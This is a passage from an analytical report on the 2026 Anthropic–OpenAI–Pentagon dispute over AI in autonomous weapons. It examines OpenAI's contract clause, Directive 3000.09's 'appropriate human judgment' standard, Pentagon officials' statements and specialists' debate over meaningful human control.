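The clause applies only "in any case where" a rule requires human control, so each use has to be assessed separately. If no rule requires it, the Pentagon can rely on its permission for all lawful purposes. Glover (2026), in *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, sees this as the main difference between the companies: OpenAI's contract would permit a weapon that complies with law and policy, while Anthropic wanted its ban to hold even if the government considered the use legal.

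The rule can come from "law, regulation, or Department policy", which for autonomous weapons mostly means policy. In *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, anonymous authors who consulted an expert in national security law wrote that Congress has regulated armed force in general but that, to their knowledge, only Pentagon policy deals specifically with autonomous weapons. OpenAI maintains that the contract holds the Pentagon to the policies in force in February 2026, but *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) disputes this.

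The clause also doesn't specify how formal a policy has to be. If the rules of engagement for a single operation count as a policy, a commander could bring the ban into force for that operation by requiring human approval of every strike, and could end it by changing the rules.

### The directive requires judgment, not control

The most problematic part of the clause is its last two words, "human control", because the directive does not use them. The directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", and The Decoder pointed out in its coverage of the deal that this standard does not make human approval mandatory.

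The Department of Defense directive uses the word "control", and the use closest to the contract's phrase is in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which requires that "operator control is retained" over the selection of targets. But the directive does not require every weapon to meet that definition.

Suppose an OpenAI model picks out targets for the munitions that the officer sends into the valley to hunt tanks, and the three senior officials have approved the system as an autonomous weapon. The officer has exercised judgment, but she does not control which tanks the munitions attack. The red line would prohibit this use, but the clause would not, because the directive doesn't require her to have that control.

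The clause may use "control" and "judgment" as synonyms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used a third term, "human responsibility for the use of force", when he announced the deal. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* found this wording close to existing Pentagon policy and short of Anthropic's red line. Responsibility could be weaker than either judgment or control because, as Glover notes, it might only mean that somebody answers for the attack afterwards.

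OpenAI had people who knew the directive's language. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, was acting under secretary of defense for policy in 2023, a post whose holder receives requests for senior review. In April 2026 she called for "appropriate human judgment" in defense uses of AI, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026). Her phrase nearly repeats the directive's wording rather than the contract's.

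### Nuclear weapons

American law comes closest to requiring human control in the case of nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", which include "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the section and describes it as directing that these weapons remain under meaningful human control.

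That description is too strong. The section uses "should", and its title in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* begins "Sense of Congress", a label Congress normally uses for statements of opinion. Even so, a Pentagon lawyer would struggle to argue that nothing requires a human action before a nuclear launch.

OpenAI's contract probably does prohibit its models from launching nuclear weapons on their own, but probably not through its ban on directing autonomous weapons. A ballistic missile flies to a target that people chose beforehand, so it is not an autonomous weapon in the directive's sense. A nuclear launch fits better under the second half of the same sentence of the contract, which keeps the model from taking over "other high-stakes decisions that require approval by a human decisionmaker". Neither the critics nor OpenAI has pointed to an equivalent of section 1638 for conventional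 weapons.

### Three ways to read the clause

The least favourable reading for OpenAI is that the clause adds nothing to existing rules. The Astral Codex Ten post argues that the law permits autonomous weapons and the contract permits whatever the law permits, so the contract language does nothing to keep OpenAI's models out of such weapons.

A somewhat more generous reading is that the clause stops the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to evade the directive. If a missile is approved only as a semi-autonomous weapon, commanders must use it as one, so Pentagon policy does in effect require human control over its targets. A crew that let an OpenAI model choose ships and fire the missile would violate the directive. They could not argue that the model was the operator, because the directive defines an operator as a person. Similarly, a base-defence gun that is exempt from senior review because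 an operator supervises it would lose that exemption if the base handed the supervision to a model.

The reading closest to OpenAI's public statements is that the clause bars any engagement without human judgment. This reading treats "human control" as a loose term for "human judgment". The directive requires human judgment for every autonomous weapon, so the condition would always be met and the ban would always apply. The word "other" in the contract supports this reading. After the part about autonomous weapons, the sentence refers to "other" decisions that require human approval, which suggests that directing such a weapon is also a decision that requires it.

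But if the condition were always met, the words "in any case where" would be unnecessary. The contract's next sentence, citing the directive, also requires rigorous testing of any AI in "autonomous and semi-autonomous systems" before deployment. That requirement would be odd if OpenAI's models could never direct an autonomous weapon, although the drafters may just have been restating general policy. Even if "control" means "judgment", the officer in the valley example has arguably already exercised it.

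The text best supports the reading about evasion, because that reading gives the condition an effect and relies on requirements that the directive contains. Under it, the clause would prohibit only what the Pentagon's own policy already forbids, so OpenAI gains only a contractual right to object if the Pentagon breaks that policy. Once the senior officials approve a weapon as autonomous, there is no requirement left to evade and the clause stops applying, but OpenAI's stated red line would still rule the weapon out.

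### The safety stack

OpenAI also relies on protections outside the clause. It argues that the agreement has "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's" because several protections work together: technical safeguards that the company runs, staff with security clearances, the contract, existing law, and a cloud-only deployment that it believes rules out fully autonomous weapons. In its FAQ, OpenAI answered "No" to the question of whether the Pentagon could use its models to power autonomous weapons, and said it was confident that this could not happen.

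OpenAI says it can check for itself whether the Pentagon crosses its red lines. The comparison with Anthropic is somewhat persuasive, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its stricter rule.

It would do this mainly through what it calls its safety stack, which includes classifiers, smaller models that monitor the main model and can block what it does. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over the stack and will not supply models without safety training. If so, OpenAI could in principle use the stack to enforce the broad red line even where the clause allows a use, for example by supplying a model that refuses to pick targets for a drone.

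Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, made this argument in a LinkedIn post that Glover quotes. In her account, the Pentagon told OpenAI it could build the model however it wanted and refuse whatever it wanted, as long as it did not try to govern military operations through usage policies. She wrote that technical controls are "often more reliable than contract clauses anyway".

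A classifier may not have the information it needs, however. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* cites an anonymous source, originally quoted by The Verge, who said that classifiers could not confirm whether a person had reviewed a decision to attack before the strike. This seems right if the classifier receives only the model's inputs and outputs. A request to pick the most dangerous of six vehicles could look the same whether an officer will study the answer or a computer will send it straight to a launcher. If OpenAI blocked every such request, it would also block officers who use the model for lawful advice.

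The same source said that classifiers would not be allowed to block anything the government considers legal. That contradicts OpenAI's claim to full discretion, and the published clause does not settle who is right. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, has suggested that the company may block some lawful uses. Astral Codex Ten found it strange that OpenAI did not make this its main argument or publish the part of the agreement that guarantees it. It also asked what would happen if OpenAI and the government disagreed about a safeguard. OpenAI has published no contract language that answers this.

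The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract update, released in September, that refers to "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, took that back within hours, and later told The Intercept that it was not final. OpenAI said that the Pentagon had proposed the wording and that OpenAI had rejected it. The Pentagon said the phrase is in none of its active contracts with the company.

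If OpenAI's account is correct, the company did defend its safety stack when the Pentagon pushed against it. But that account is hard to reconcile with another part of Mulligan's post, where she wrote that the Pentagon "was not asking us to modify how our models behave". She may have meant only the final round of talks. The 27 February version has the same heading about testing and refining "Mission Models", but all the text under it is blacked out.

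OpenAI may also have added some of the safeguards after signing the contract. In its May letter to Amnesty, OpenAI wrote that it "will incorporate technical guardrails" to refuse, limit or redirect prohibited requests. It did not say which were already working.

### Cleared staff and the right to terminate

OpenAI promised that engineers with security clearances would work alongside the military and that safety and alignment researchers, also with clearances, would be "in the loop". This is different from requiring a person in the loop to approve each target, and OpenAI has never claimed that its researchers would approve attacks. Altman reportedly told staff in early March that the company does "not get to make operational decisions".

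Under the contract version that The Intercept obtained, the engineers help government employees set up and use the system, and may work in "warfighting support settings" that include combatant commands. An engineer there might well notice if a unit started feeding the model's answers directly into a weapon. The public text does not specify whether the engineer could stop it, or whom at OpenAI they could tell if the work was classified. The expert whom Astral Codex Ten consulted was very sceptical that the Pentagon would keep OpenAI staff meaningfully in the loop in sensitive settings.

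If the Pentagon violated the contract, OpenAI could terminate it, "as with any contract". But if the clause permits a properly approved autonomous weapon, OpenAI could hardly terminate over it, even though the weapon would cross the stated red line. For actual violations, the letter to Amnesty describes a milder first step, in which OpenAI would "work with the Department to remediate". Astral Codex Ten also asked what would stop the Pentagon from retaliating against OpenAI as it had against Anthropic.

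Some former OpenAI employees were also unconvinced. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's robotics and consumer hardware work, resigned on 7 March. She said that lethal autonomy without human authorization and surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight deserved more deliberation than they got. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said the agreement's language was "designed to allow optionality for leadership". The words she singled out came from the discussion of surveillance, but the weapons ban also leaves plenty of options because it applies only when another rule requires human control.

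### The March amendment and later statements

OpenAI changed the agreement within days, but only on surveillance. After a public backlash, Altman approached Emil Michael to rework it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and admitted to employees that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". On 2 March OpenAI published two new sentences against domestic surveillance, including surveillance with data bought from commercial brokers. It also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use its services. Axios reported that the two sides had not yet signed the new language.

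The weapons clause did not change. The new surveillance language opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", but it then states that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, whether or not another rule requires a human to be involved. A similar sentence about directing autonomous weapons would have put the red line into the contract. OpenAI has not said whether it asked for one.

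OpenAI has announced no change to the weapons clause since then. It has repeated the red line in the May letter, in a statement to The Intercept in September, and in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), published on 8 July, which calls it a contractual restriction. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported the same wording on 26 November. It attributes the wording to the principles OpenAI issued in July, but the red line is in the statement that accompanied them, and the principles themselves are more permissive.

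OpenAI's principles rule out systems that "autonomously identify, select, and engage targets" without appropriate human authorization and limits set by people. But OpenAI explains that appropriate judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People must make informed decisions about the type of target, the duration, the area and the other constraints on use. The officer made much the same decisions before she sent her munitions into the valley. The principles would subject a system like hers to "heightened scrutiny", but would not automatically exclude it.

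In one respect, OpenAI's own rules for choosing which uses to support require more than Anthropic has asked for. Human judgment must be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and OpenAI says it will consider whether reviewers can assess the system's output and intervene. Review by the officer with 90 seconds to deal with several hundred drones might not meet that standard. However, OpenAI has not said that the Pentagon accepted these rules as contract terms.

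OpenAI describes its contractual restrictions as "consistent with" the principles. They could be, if the contract is stricter and rules out some weapons that the principles would allow. But OpenAI may instead understand "direct autonomous weapons" to mean directing them without appropriate human judgment. In that case, the red line would permit the munitions in the valley, although its wording makes no exception for weapons directed with such judgment.

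## The Pentagon's position: humans decide, so no company limit is needed

Pentagon officials say that people, not AI, make decisions to kill, and that they do not want weapons that work without any human involvement. They still rejected Anthropic's ban because they do not think a company should set limits on how the military fights.

### What Parnell and Hegseth said

On Thursday 26 February 2026, the day before Anthropic's deadline, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on X that the Pentagon did not "want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement" (ClickOrlando, 2026, *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways*, an Associated Press report). He asked Anthropic to allow the use of Claude "for all lawful purposes", which he called a simple, common-sense request. He also wrote that the Pentagon would not let any company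 "dictate the terms" of its operational decisions (Salcedo, 2026, *Pentagon's Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*). The Republic noted that he gave no details of what the lawful purposes would include.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had taken the same position in private two days earlier. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that he told Amodei he would not let any company dictate the terms of operational decisions or object to individual uses.

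Hegseth's best-known statement on the subject is Bloomberg's paraphrase, which was that the US doesn't let AI make lethal targeting decisions (Tarabay, Tiron and Judson, 2026). His actual words in the transcript were "AI is not making lethal decisions" (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026).

Hegseth was testifying on 30 April, two months into the war with Iran. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked him about strikes on schools and hospitals, and complained that he had not ruled out letting AI make final targeting decisions. When Senator Mike Rounds gave him time to reply, Hegseth said, "There is a human in the loop on decisions that are made", and called the contrary suggestion "a classic Anthropic talking point". He made the statement about lethal decisions later, at the end of an exchange with Senator Jacky Rosen, who wanted a promise that a human would always be in the loop.

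### The case against a company's limit

The Pentagon first argues that it already has plenty of rules. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, told Pirate Wires that the Pentagon, the Federal Aviation Administration and other regulators impose all kinds of restrictions and safety tests. The law of war makes commanders responsible for whom they attack. Under Directive 3000.09, three senior officials review most new kinds of lethal autonomous weapon, and experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive's latest revision had turned a vague review into a procedure people could follow. A company's ban would add a rule that the company had written and would presumably want to interpret.

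Officials also argue that these choices belong to an elected government. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but neither can replace Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth told the senators that Anthropic's terms were "like Boeing giving us airplanes and telling us who we can shoot at". According to Semafor's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies*, military officials already believed in January that they should decide how to use AI, as with anything else they buy. Amodei partly agrees, since he thinks Congress should set the rules in the long run. Company limits could also leave a military that buys from several AI companies with several definitions of an autonomous weapon, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's already differ.

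Michael's most urgent argument concerns troops in the middle of an operation. He traced it to the raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, which the military carried out with Palantir, a software contractor whose products use Claude. Michael said a senior Anthropic executive later asked someone at Palantir how the military had used Claude. A Palantir executive reported the conversation to the Pentagon, worried that Anthropic might "pull that software at any time" if it disapproved of an operation. Anthropic said this account was false and that it had held only routine technical discussions with its partners.

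If software that soldiers depend on stopped working during a raid, some of them could die. But Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its limits, so it probably could not have stopped a raid in progress. It could have trained a later version to refuse certain requests. Testing each new version before troops rely on it would protect them from such refusals better than a contract allowing all lawful purposes, because a model can still refuse requests that the contract allows.

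The Boeing comparison works better against Amodei's argument that too few people could end up commanding too much force. That argument is about how a government should control its army, so Hegseth has a stronger case for saying that a supplier should not decide. The comparison is weaker against Amodei's claim that today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. An aircraft manufacturer doesn't choose targets, but it does specify the speeds and loads at which its aircraft is safe, and an air force has good reason to heed a similar warning about AI models.

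Even so, the argument about elected government mainly shows that the Pentagon may reject Anthropic's terms and buy from another company, which nobody disputed in the California case, but it doesn't establish that a company must sell its product for every lawful use.

### What "human involvement" rules out

Parnell's wording is almost the same as that of Amodei, who objected to weapons that "fire without any human involvement". Yet the two sides could not agree on a contract, and Anthropic complained that the Pentagon's last offer had "made virtually no progress" on preventing Claude's use in fully autonomous weapons.

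One reason may be that "human involvement" can mean very little. An officer who sends munitions into a valley to hunt tanks is involved, so Parnell's statement doesn't rule out those munitions, even though the directive classes them as autonomous weapons.

Parnell's statement appears to exclude no weapon that the directive permits. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, concludes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography", because the directive limits each weapon to the time and area its commander intends. If he is right, every autonomous weapon the Pentagon fields involves a person, who has to set those bounds.

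Michael described a more extreme case a week after Parnell's post. He said it was impractical to have people in space to aim the Golden Dome missile shield's orbital interceptors in the seconds available, and that AI might tell a warhead from a decoy and choose which weapon to use. Pirate Wires reported that he "certainly does not deny" wanting autonomous weapons. His plans are consistent with Parnell's statement if switching the shield on beforehand counts as human involvement, or if somebody on the ground can still stop it.

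### How both senses of "humans decide" work

The Pentagon's sense of a human decision predates the dispute. Former officials writing in War on the Rocks suggested dropping talk of humans being "in the loop", because it falsely implies "continuous human oversight at the tactical level", which even existing conventional weapons lack. For example, a crew cannot control a "fire and forget" missile after launching it. The officials preferred the term "human judgment", meaning the accountable role that people play in authorising the use of force.

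In this sense, the officer in the valley example made the lethal decision, because she knew what the munitions would attack and accepted responsibility for it. The munitions carried out her decision. Hegseth could truthfully say of her attack that "humans make decisions".

Many listeners would take "lethal decision" to mean choosing the particular person or vehicle to destroy. In that sense, his statement would be false if AI picked the tanks in the same attack. "Human in the loop" makes the misunderstanding more likely, because it usually means that a person approves each target, and nobody approved these tanks.

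The Pentagon's sense of "humans decide" is reasonable when the officer can predict the result. If she sends the munitions into an empty valley for an hour, she knows roughly what they will hit. If she sends them across a province for a week, she has still made a decision, but she knows much less about what they will hit. Deveraux (2026), in a US Army War College monograph, urges the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgment throughout the engagement rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating a lethal autonomous weapon. Deveraux broadly accepts the Pentagon's approach, but the recommendation implies that the policy still doesn't clearly define "appropriate human judgment."

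Hegseth's statements may also be true in the ordinary sense, if he meant only the war he was being questioned about. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that sources told CNN that AI tools, including Claude, flagged possible targets in Iran for commanders. No evidence has emerged that a language model fired a weapon there.

The Pentagon went further in its reply to CNN, in which an official said that, according to the 2023 directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" whenever the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive contains no such statement. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that "human in the loop" had never appeared in Pentagon policy, and the revision did not add it.

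### Practice and commitment

The statement "AI is not making lethal decisions" describes the present. Rosen asked whether there would *always* be a human in the loop when the military uses AI for lethal targeting. Hegseth replied, "We follow the law, and humans make decisions." She pressed him and read out the directive's sentence on appropriate levels of human judgment. The committee's chairman, Roger Wicker, tried to help by suggesting that the answer was yes. Hegseth said, "The answer is we follow the law, absolutely."

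A future defense secretary could approve an AI weapon that selects its own targets without breaking any of Hegseth's promises to follow the law. Lyngaas reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting but sets no explicit limits on where they may use AI in the kill chain. The Pentagon's directive is policy, not law, and it does not require a human in the loop either.

He came closest to a commitment when Rosen asked him to confirm that a human would always be in the loop. "That is part of our terms of service anyway," he said. "It is how we operate." He did not say which terms he meant. If the Pentagon's contracts required a person to approve each target, they would be stricter than Anthropic's ban, which probably allows supervised weapons. OpenAI's published clause does not require such approval, because it applies only where another rule demands human control.

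President Trump sounded firmer. Good Morning America (2026) reports that he told Time magazine in early April that a human would always make lethal decisions, and quotes him as saying "I wouldn't allow AI to do it." A president can order this, but an interview remark does not bind the Pentagon or the next president.

The officials may have been sincere about what they want, since the Pentagon could reject a supplier's limit on principle while having no plans to cross it. But without a binding rule, the assurance depends only on the current officials' intentions, and Trump has since ordered an update of the directive.

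Congress could set the rule. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls for a "statutory floor on human involvement in lethal engagement decisions", but accepts that autonomy is valuable where speed matters or communications fail. The wording would matter as much in a statute as in a contract. A law that copied Parnell's phrase would change very little, but one that required a human in the loop for every engagement could make Michael's orbital interceptors unlawful.

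### The January 2026 AI strategy memo

Hegseth had decided against company limits weeks before the public dispute. On 9 January he issued a memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), on the department's plan to become an "AI-first" fighting force. It was one of three coordinated memos on AI, data and innovation, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight. Hegseth followed the memos with a speech on 12 January.

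Under the heading "Responsible AI", Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic's two limits were incompatible with that language, however narrowly the company defined them.

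The "any lawful use" term would allow the Pentagon to use a model in a way that broke the directive but was still lawful, because the directive is not a law. A supplier whose contract contained only that term would have no contractual ground for objecting. Officials who defend the term by citing "law and policy" are relying on two safeguards, but the term mentions only the law.

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) alleges that the January memo "apparently removed" the requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force.

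The published memo does not do this. It never mentions Directive 3000.09, human judgment or the approval of autonomous weapons. In April, Rosen quoted the requirement as current policy and Hegseth did not object, and CNN reported in May that the directive was still in effect. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive, which would have been odd if the directive's central standard had already been dropped. Scharre wrote in 2023 that changing the phrase would have been "very significant", because American diplomats had built their position at the United Nations around it. The memo has a classified annex, but Human Rights Watch cites nothing from it.

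The memo contains better grounds for concern than the one Human Rights Watch chose. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system does what people intend. He also listed testing and certification among the areas where the Pentagon must eliminate "blockers". The directive relies on rigorous testing to show that a weapon will behave as its operators expect, so weaker testing would undermine human judgment even if the directive's wording on it stayed the same.

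He also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to "waive non-statutory requirements". The senior review is a non-statutory requirement, and it can delay a weapon. The memo does not specify whether the board may waive the review, and the directive already has its own waiver procedure, under which only the deputy secretary can grant a waiver. Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, sets up the board and is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development.

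Finally, Hegseth told the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to bring "all existing AI policy guidance" into line with the memo. The directive is mainly about weapons, with or without AI, so it may not count as AI guidance. But it requires any AI in these weapons to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles and its strategy for responsible AI, which clearly do count. Officials could therefore change what the directive requires in practice by rewriting those documents.

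### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to use far more of these systems. On 29 April, the day before his Senate testimony, Hegseth told a House committee that he would soon announce a "sub-unified command of autonomous warfare". The Pentagon had just requested about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had previously received roughly $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts (2026).

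The plan had grown by 30 September, when Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a four-star officer will lead it and that it will have "service-like authorities" to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported in October that each armed service will also set up a component command.

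The command does not exist yet. The team's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, set out the next steps in a 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). They plan to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December, send Trump a choice of commander by 7 January and have the command operating by 1 October 2027. A new unified combatant command needs legislation, but they wrote that if Congress does not pass any, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

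The command's name suggests more about weapons that choose their own targets than officials have said. Under its approved mission statement, it will build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". An unmanned drone may have a pilot on the ground who picks every target, and such a drone would not count as autonomous under the directive. When Hegseth talked about moving decisions closer to frontline units, he was describing how the Pentagon buys equipment.

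Neither the announcement, as Vincent reported it, nor the mission statement specifies what people will decide when these systems attack. The command must still follow the directive, which applies to every organisation in the Pentagon and requires senior review of some autonomous weapons.

The new command fits awkwardly into the directive's division of duties. Under the directive, the services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies are responsible for designing and testing these weapons and submitting them for review, while the other combatant commanders have duties about how to use them. A command that both buys weapons and fights with them would need both sets of duties, which the officials updating the directive could assign in one sentence.

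## What outside specialists take the phrase to mean

Outside specialists don't agree on what a "fully autonomous weapon" is either. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive in 2023 and now teaches at the University of Pennsylvania, wants people to stop using the phrase. Human Rights Watch and other campaigners ask instead whether a person has "meaningful human control" over an attack. In September 2026 a UN expert group agreed on a definition of "lethal" autonomous weapons that doesn't use the word "fully".

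### Why Horowitz rejects the phrase

Horowitz discussed the dispute twice in March 2026 on ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider's podcast. In *EMERGENCY POD* (Schneider, 2026), the transcript of an episode about the new war with Iran, he said "nobody should ever use that phrase" about "fully autonomous weapon system." In a longer interview, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he gave the reason that "nobody knows what they mean" and said others copy the phrase because Anthropic uses it.

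This is slightly unfair to Amodei, who did define the phrase in his statement of 26 February. But his definition doesn't make clear whether supervised weapons count, and that matters a lot for Horowitz's main example. Horowitz points out that about 40 militaries have deployed what the directive calls autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. Many are defensive guns on ships, which can shoot down missiles by themselves once an operator switches them to that mode. Somebody who wants to ban "autonomous weapons" might not realize that the ban would cover these guns.

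Horowitz adds that campaigners' definitions may cover even older weapons, because they include many precision-guided ones. The Red Cross definition, quoted in Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare*, could have this effect because it covers any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention, and counts searching, detecting and tracking as parts of selecting. A missile whose seeker finds its target after launch does several of those things, although the directive would class it as semi-autonomous if the crew had chosen the target.

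Paul Scharre, who also worked on the directive and led the drafting of its 2012 version, discussed the dispute in Odd Lots' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a podcast interview. He said munitions that hunt for targets on their own are not yet in widespread use, apart from narrow examples going back to the 1980s. This doesn't contradict Horowitz, who counts guns that defend a ship, because Scharre was talking about weapons that search for something to attack.

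Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in the first ChinaTalk episode, "If you put 'autonomous weapons' in a contract, please define 'autonomous weapon.' I'll wait." OpenAI's published clause uses the term without defining it, though it cites the directive.

### A refusal of something nobody had requested

Horowitz largely sides with Anthropic on the substance. He told Schneider that the last thing anyone should do is put Claude, "trained on the slop of the internet", in a weapon. The military would do better with a narrow algorithm trained on a specialised set of images, for example of Russian tanks. That weapon would still be autonomous and could still be driven by AI. So even a perfectly enforced ban on using Claude would only keep one unsuitable kind of software out of autonomous weapons, and would not keep the Pentagon from having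 them.

He also thinks the dispute was unnecessary because, as far as he knows, the Pentagon was not trying to get Anthropic to build such weapons. He called it "a theoretical fight about future potential use cases and who gets to decide", made worse by personalities and politics. His best evidence is that the Pentagon immediately signed a deal with OpenAI, which says it has a similar red line.

Amodei's remark that nobody in the military had yet run into his limits supports Horowitz. But Emil Michael was interested in drone swarms and orbital interceptors, so the future uses were not purely imaginary. Horowitz had left the government by then and may not have known about every plan. A contract also has to cover future uses, and it would have been odd for Anthropic to wait for an objectionable request before stating its limits.

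### Responsibility under the law of war

Horowitz says the directive has "nothing to do" with what keeps humans involved in battlefield decisions, though many people treated it as the only thing preventing the Pentagon from using killer robots. In his account, the directive governs how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons. Separate guidance on the use of force, written by lawyers and tied to treaties, governs the decision to use them.

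Under the law of war, commanders must distinguish military targets from civilians and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage they expect. These duties are the same whether the weapon is a bow and arrow, a radar-guided missile or an autonomous drone. Horowitz told Schneider that even if the Pentagon had no policy on autonomous weapons, the outcomes "shouldn't be very different", because its testing system and weapons approval standards would remain.

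An officer who sends munitions into a valley to hunt tanks must judge beforehand whether they can tell a bus from a tank and whether buses are likely to be on the road. If the munitions destroy a bus, she cannot defend herself by saying that they selected it. Horowitz is right that this duty to judge beforehand doesn't come from the directive and would remain if the directive were repealed.

It is less clear how much the duty requires. Dorsey and colleagues argue that it is unresolved how military personnel are to uphold the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution when they rely on algorithms to choose targets. The law makes the officer responsible, but that does not settle how well she must understand the software or whether she must be able to recall the munitions. The directive, which Horowitz worked on, partly fills this gap by requiring adequate training, a clear interface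 and limits on time and area, so it does somewhat more than he suggests.

His account is also a problem for anyone relying on OpenAI's clause, which applies only where some other rule requires human control. If the law requires only that someone be responsible for a weapon, as an archer is responsible for an arrow she can no longer control, the clause wouldn't apply.

Schneider asked what good the law is if a defense secretary tells commanders to kill everybody on a boat and no inspector general investigates. Horowitz answered that this would be a problem with whether the Pentagon follows the law, not with AI. He said it might be a reason to refuse to do business with the Pentagon at all, but it was not an argument about autonomous weapons in particular.

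This answer doesn't account for Amodei's point about soldiers who refuse orders. That point makes autonomous weapons a greater concern if a defense secretary might break the law.

### Meaningful human control

The campaigners' central term is "meaningful human control". In a review of the 2023 directive written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, Human Rights Watch proposed three rules:

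1. a ban on weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control;
2. a ban on autonomous weapons that target people;
3. regulations to ensure that nobody uses any other autonomous weapon without meaningful human control.

The case for these rules is that a person must be able to judge an attack and answer for it. In its March response to the Anthropic dispute, Human Rights Watch argued that autonomous weapons would have difficulty distinguishing civilians from combatants, partly because they miss subtle cues to a person's intentions. It added that operators and developers would be hard to hold accountable because the software is opaque and unpredictable, and that biases in the software could disproportionately harm people of colour, women and people with disabilities.

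The campaigners prefer "control" to the directive's "judgment" because they think control includes the physical act as well as the mental one. For example, an officer could use excellent judgment before a launch and then be unable to stop the weapon when a school bus appears.

American officials have repeatedly objected to the word "control" in international talks, and the 2023 revision deleted several uses of it from the directive. A Pentagon official told campaigners that one deletion was for "technical accuracy", because people kept asking how control differed from judgment. Three years after the revision, the Pentagon signed a contract with OpenAI whose weapons clause depends on the phrase "human control". The drafters may have been careless, but the earlier objections and deletions make it harder to assume that the Pentagon regards "control" and "judgment" as synonyms.

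Unlike Anthropic's test, the campaigners' test concerns the quality of the human role. The officer with 90 seconds to deal with several hundred drones hardly has meaningful control, so the campaigners would have good grounds to call for a ban even if Amodei's definition does not cover her weapon. But they would regulate rather than ban some weapons that the directive calls autonomous. The munitions in the valley are aimed at tanks, not at people as such, and with a one-hour limit and no civilians nearby, the officer's control over them might well count as meaningful.

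Human Rights Watch complains that "appropriate" leaves it unclear what level is enough or who decides, and "meaningful" is open to the same complaint. But a weapon that fell short of the campaigners' proposed standard would be illegal, whereas the directive lets Pentagon officials decide whether a weapon falls short.

Past accidents show why campaigners want more than a human presence. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Scharre recalls that the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, with humans "in the loop" both times. The operators did not properly understand what the system was doing. According to Probasco, Patriot training documents had basically told crews to switch the system on and leave it alone because it was smarter than they were.

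She contrasted this with the Navy, which told operators of its similar Aegis system that any mistake would be entirely their fault. That did not prevent the American cruiser *Vincennes* from shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to Probasco, the system was right and the crew didn't trust it. More human control would have helped in the first case, but in the second it might have made no difference or done harm.

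### Whether an accountable commander is enough

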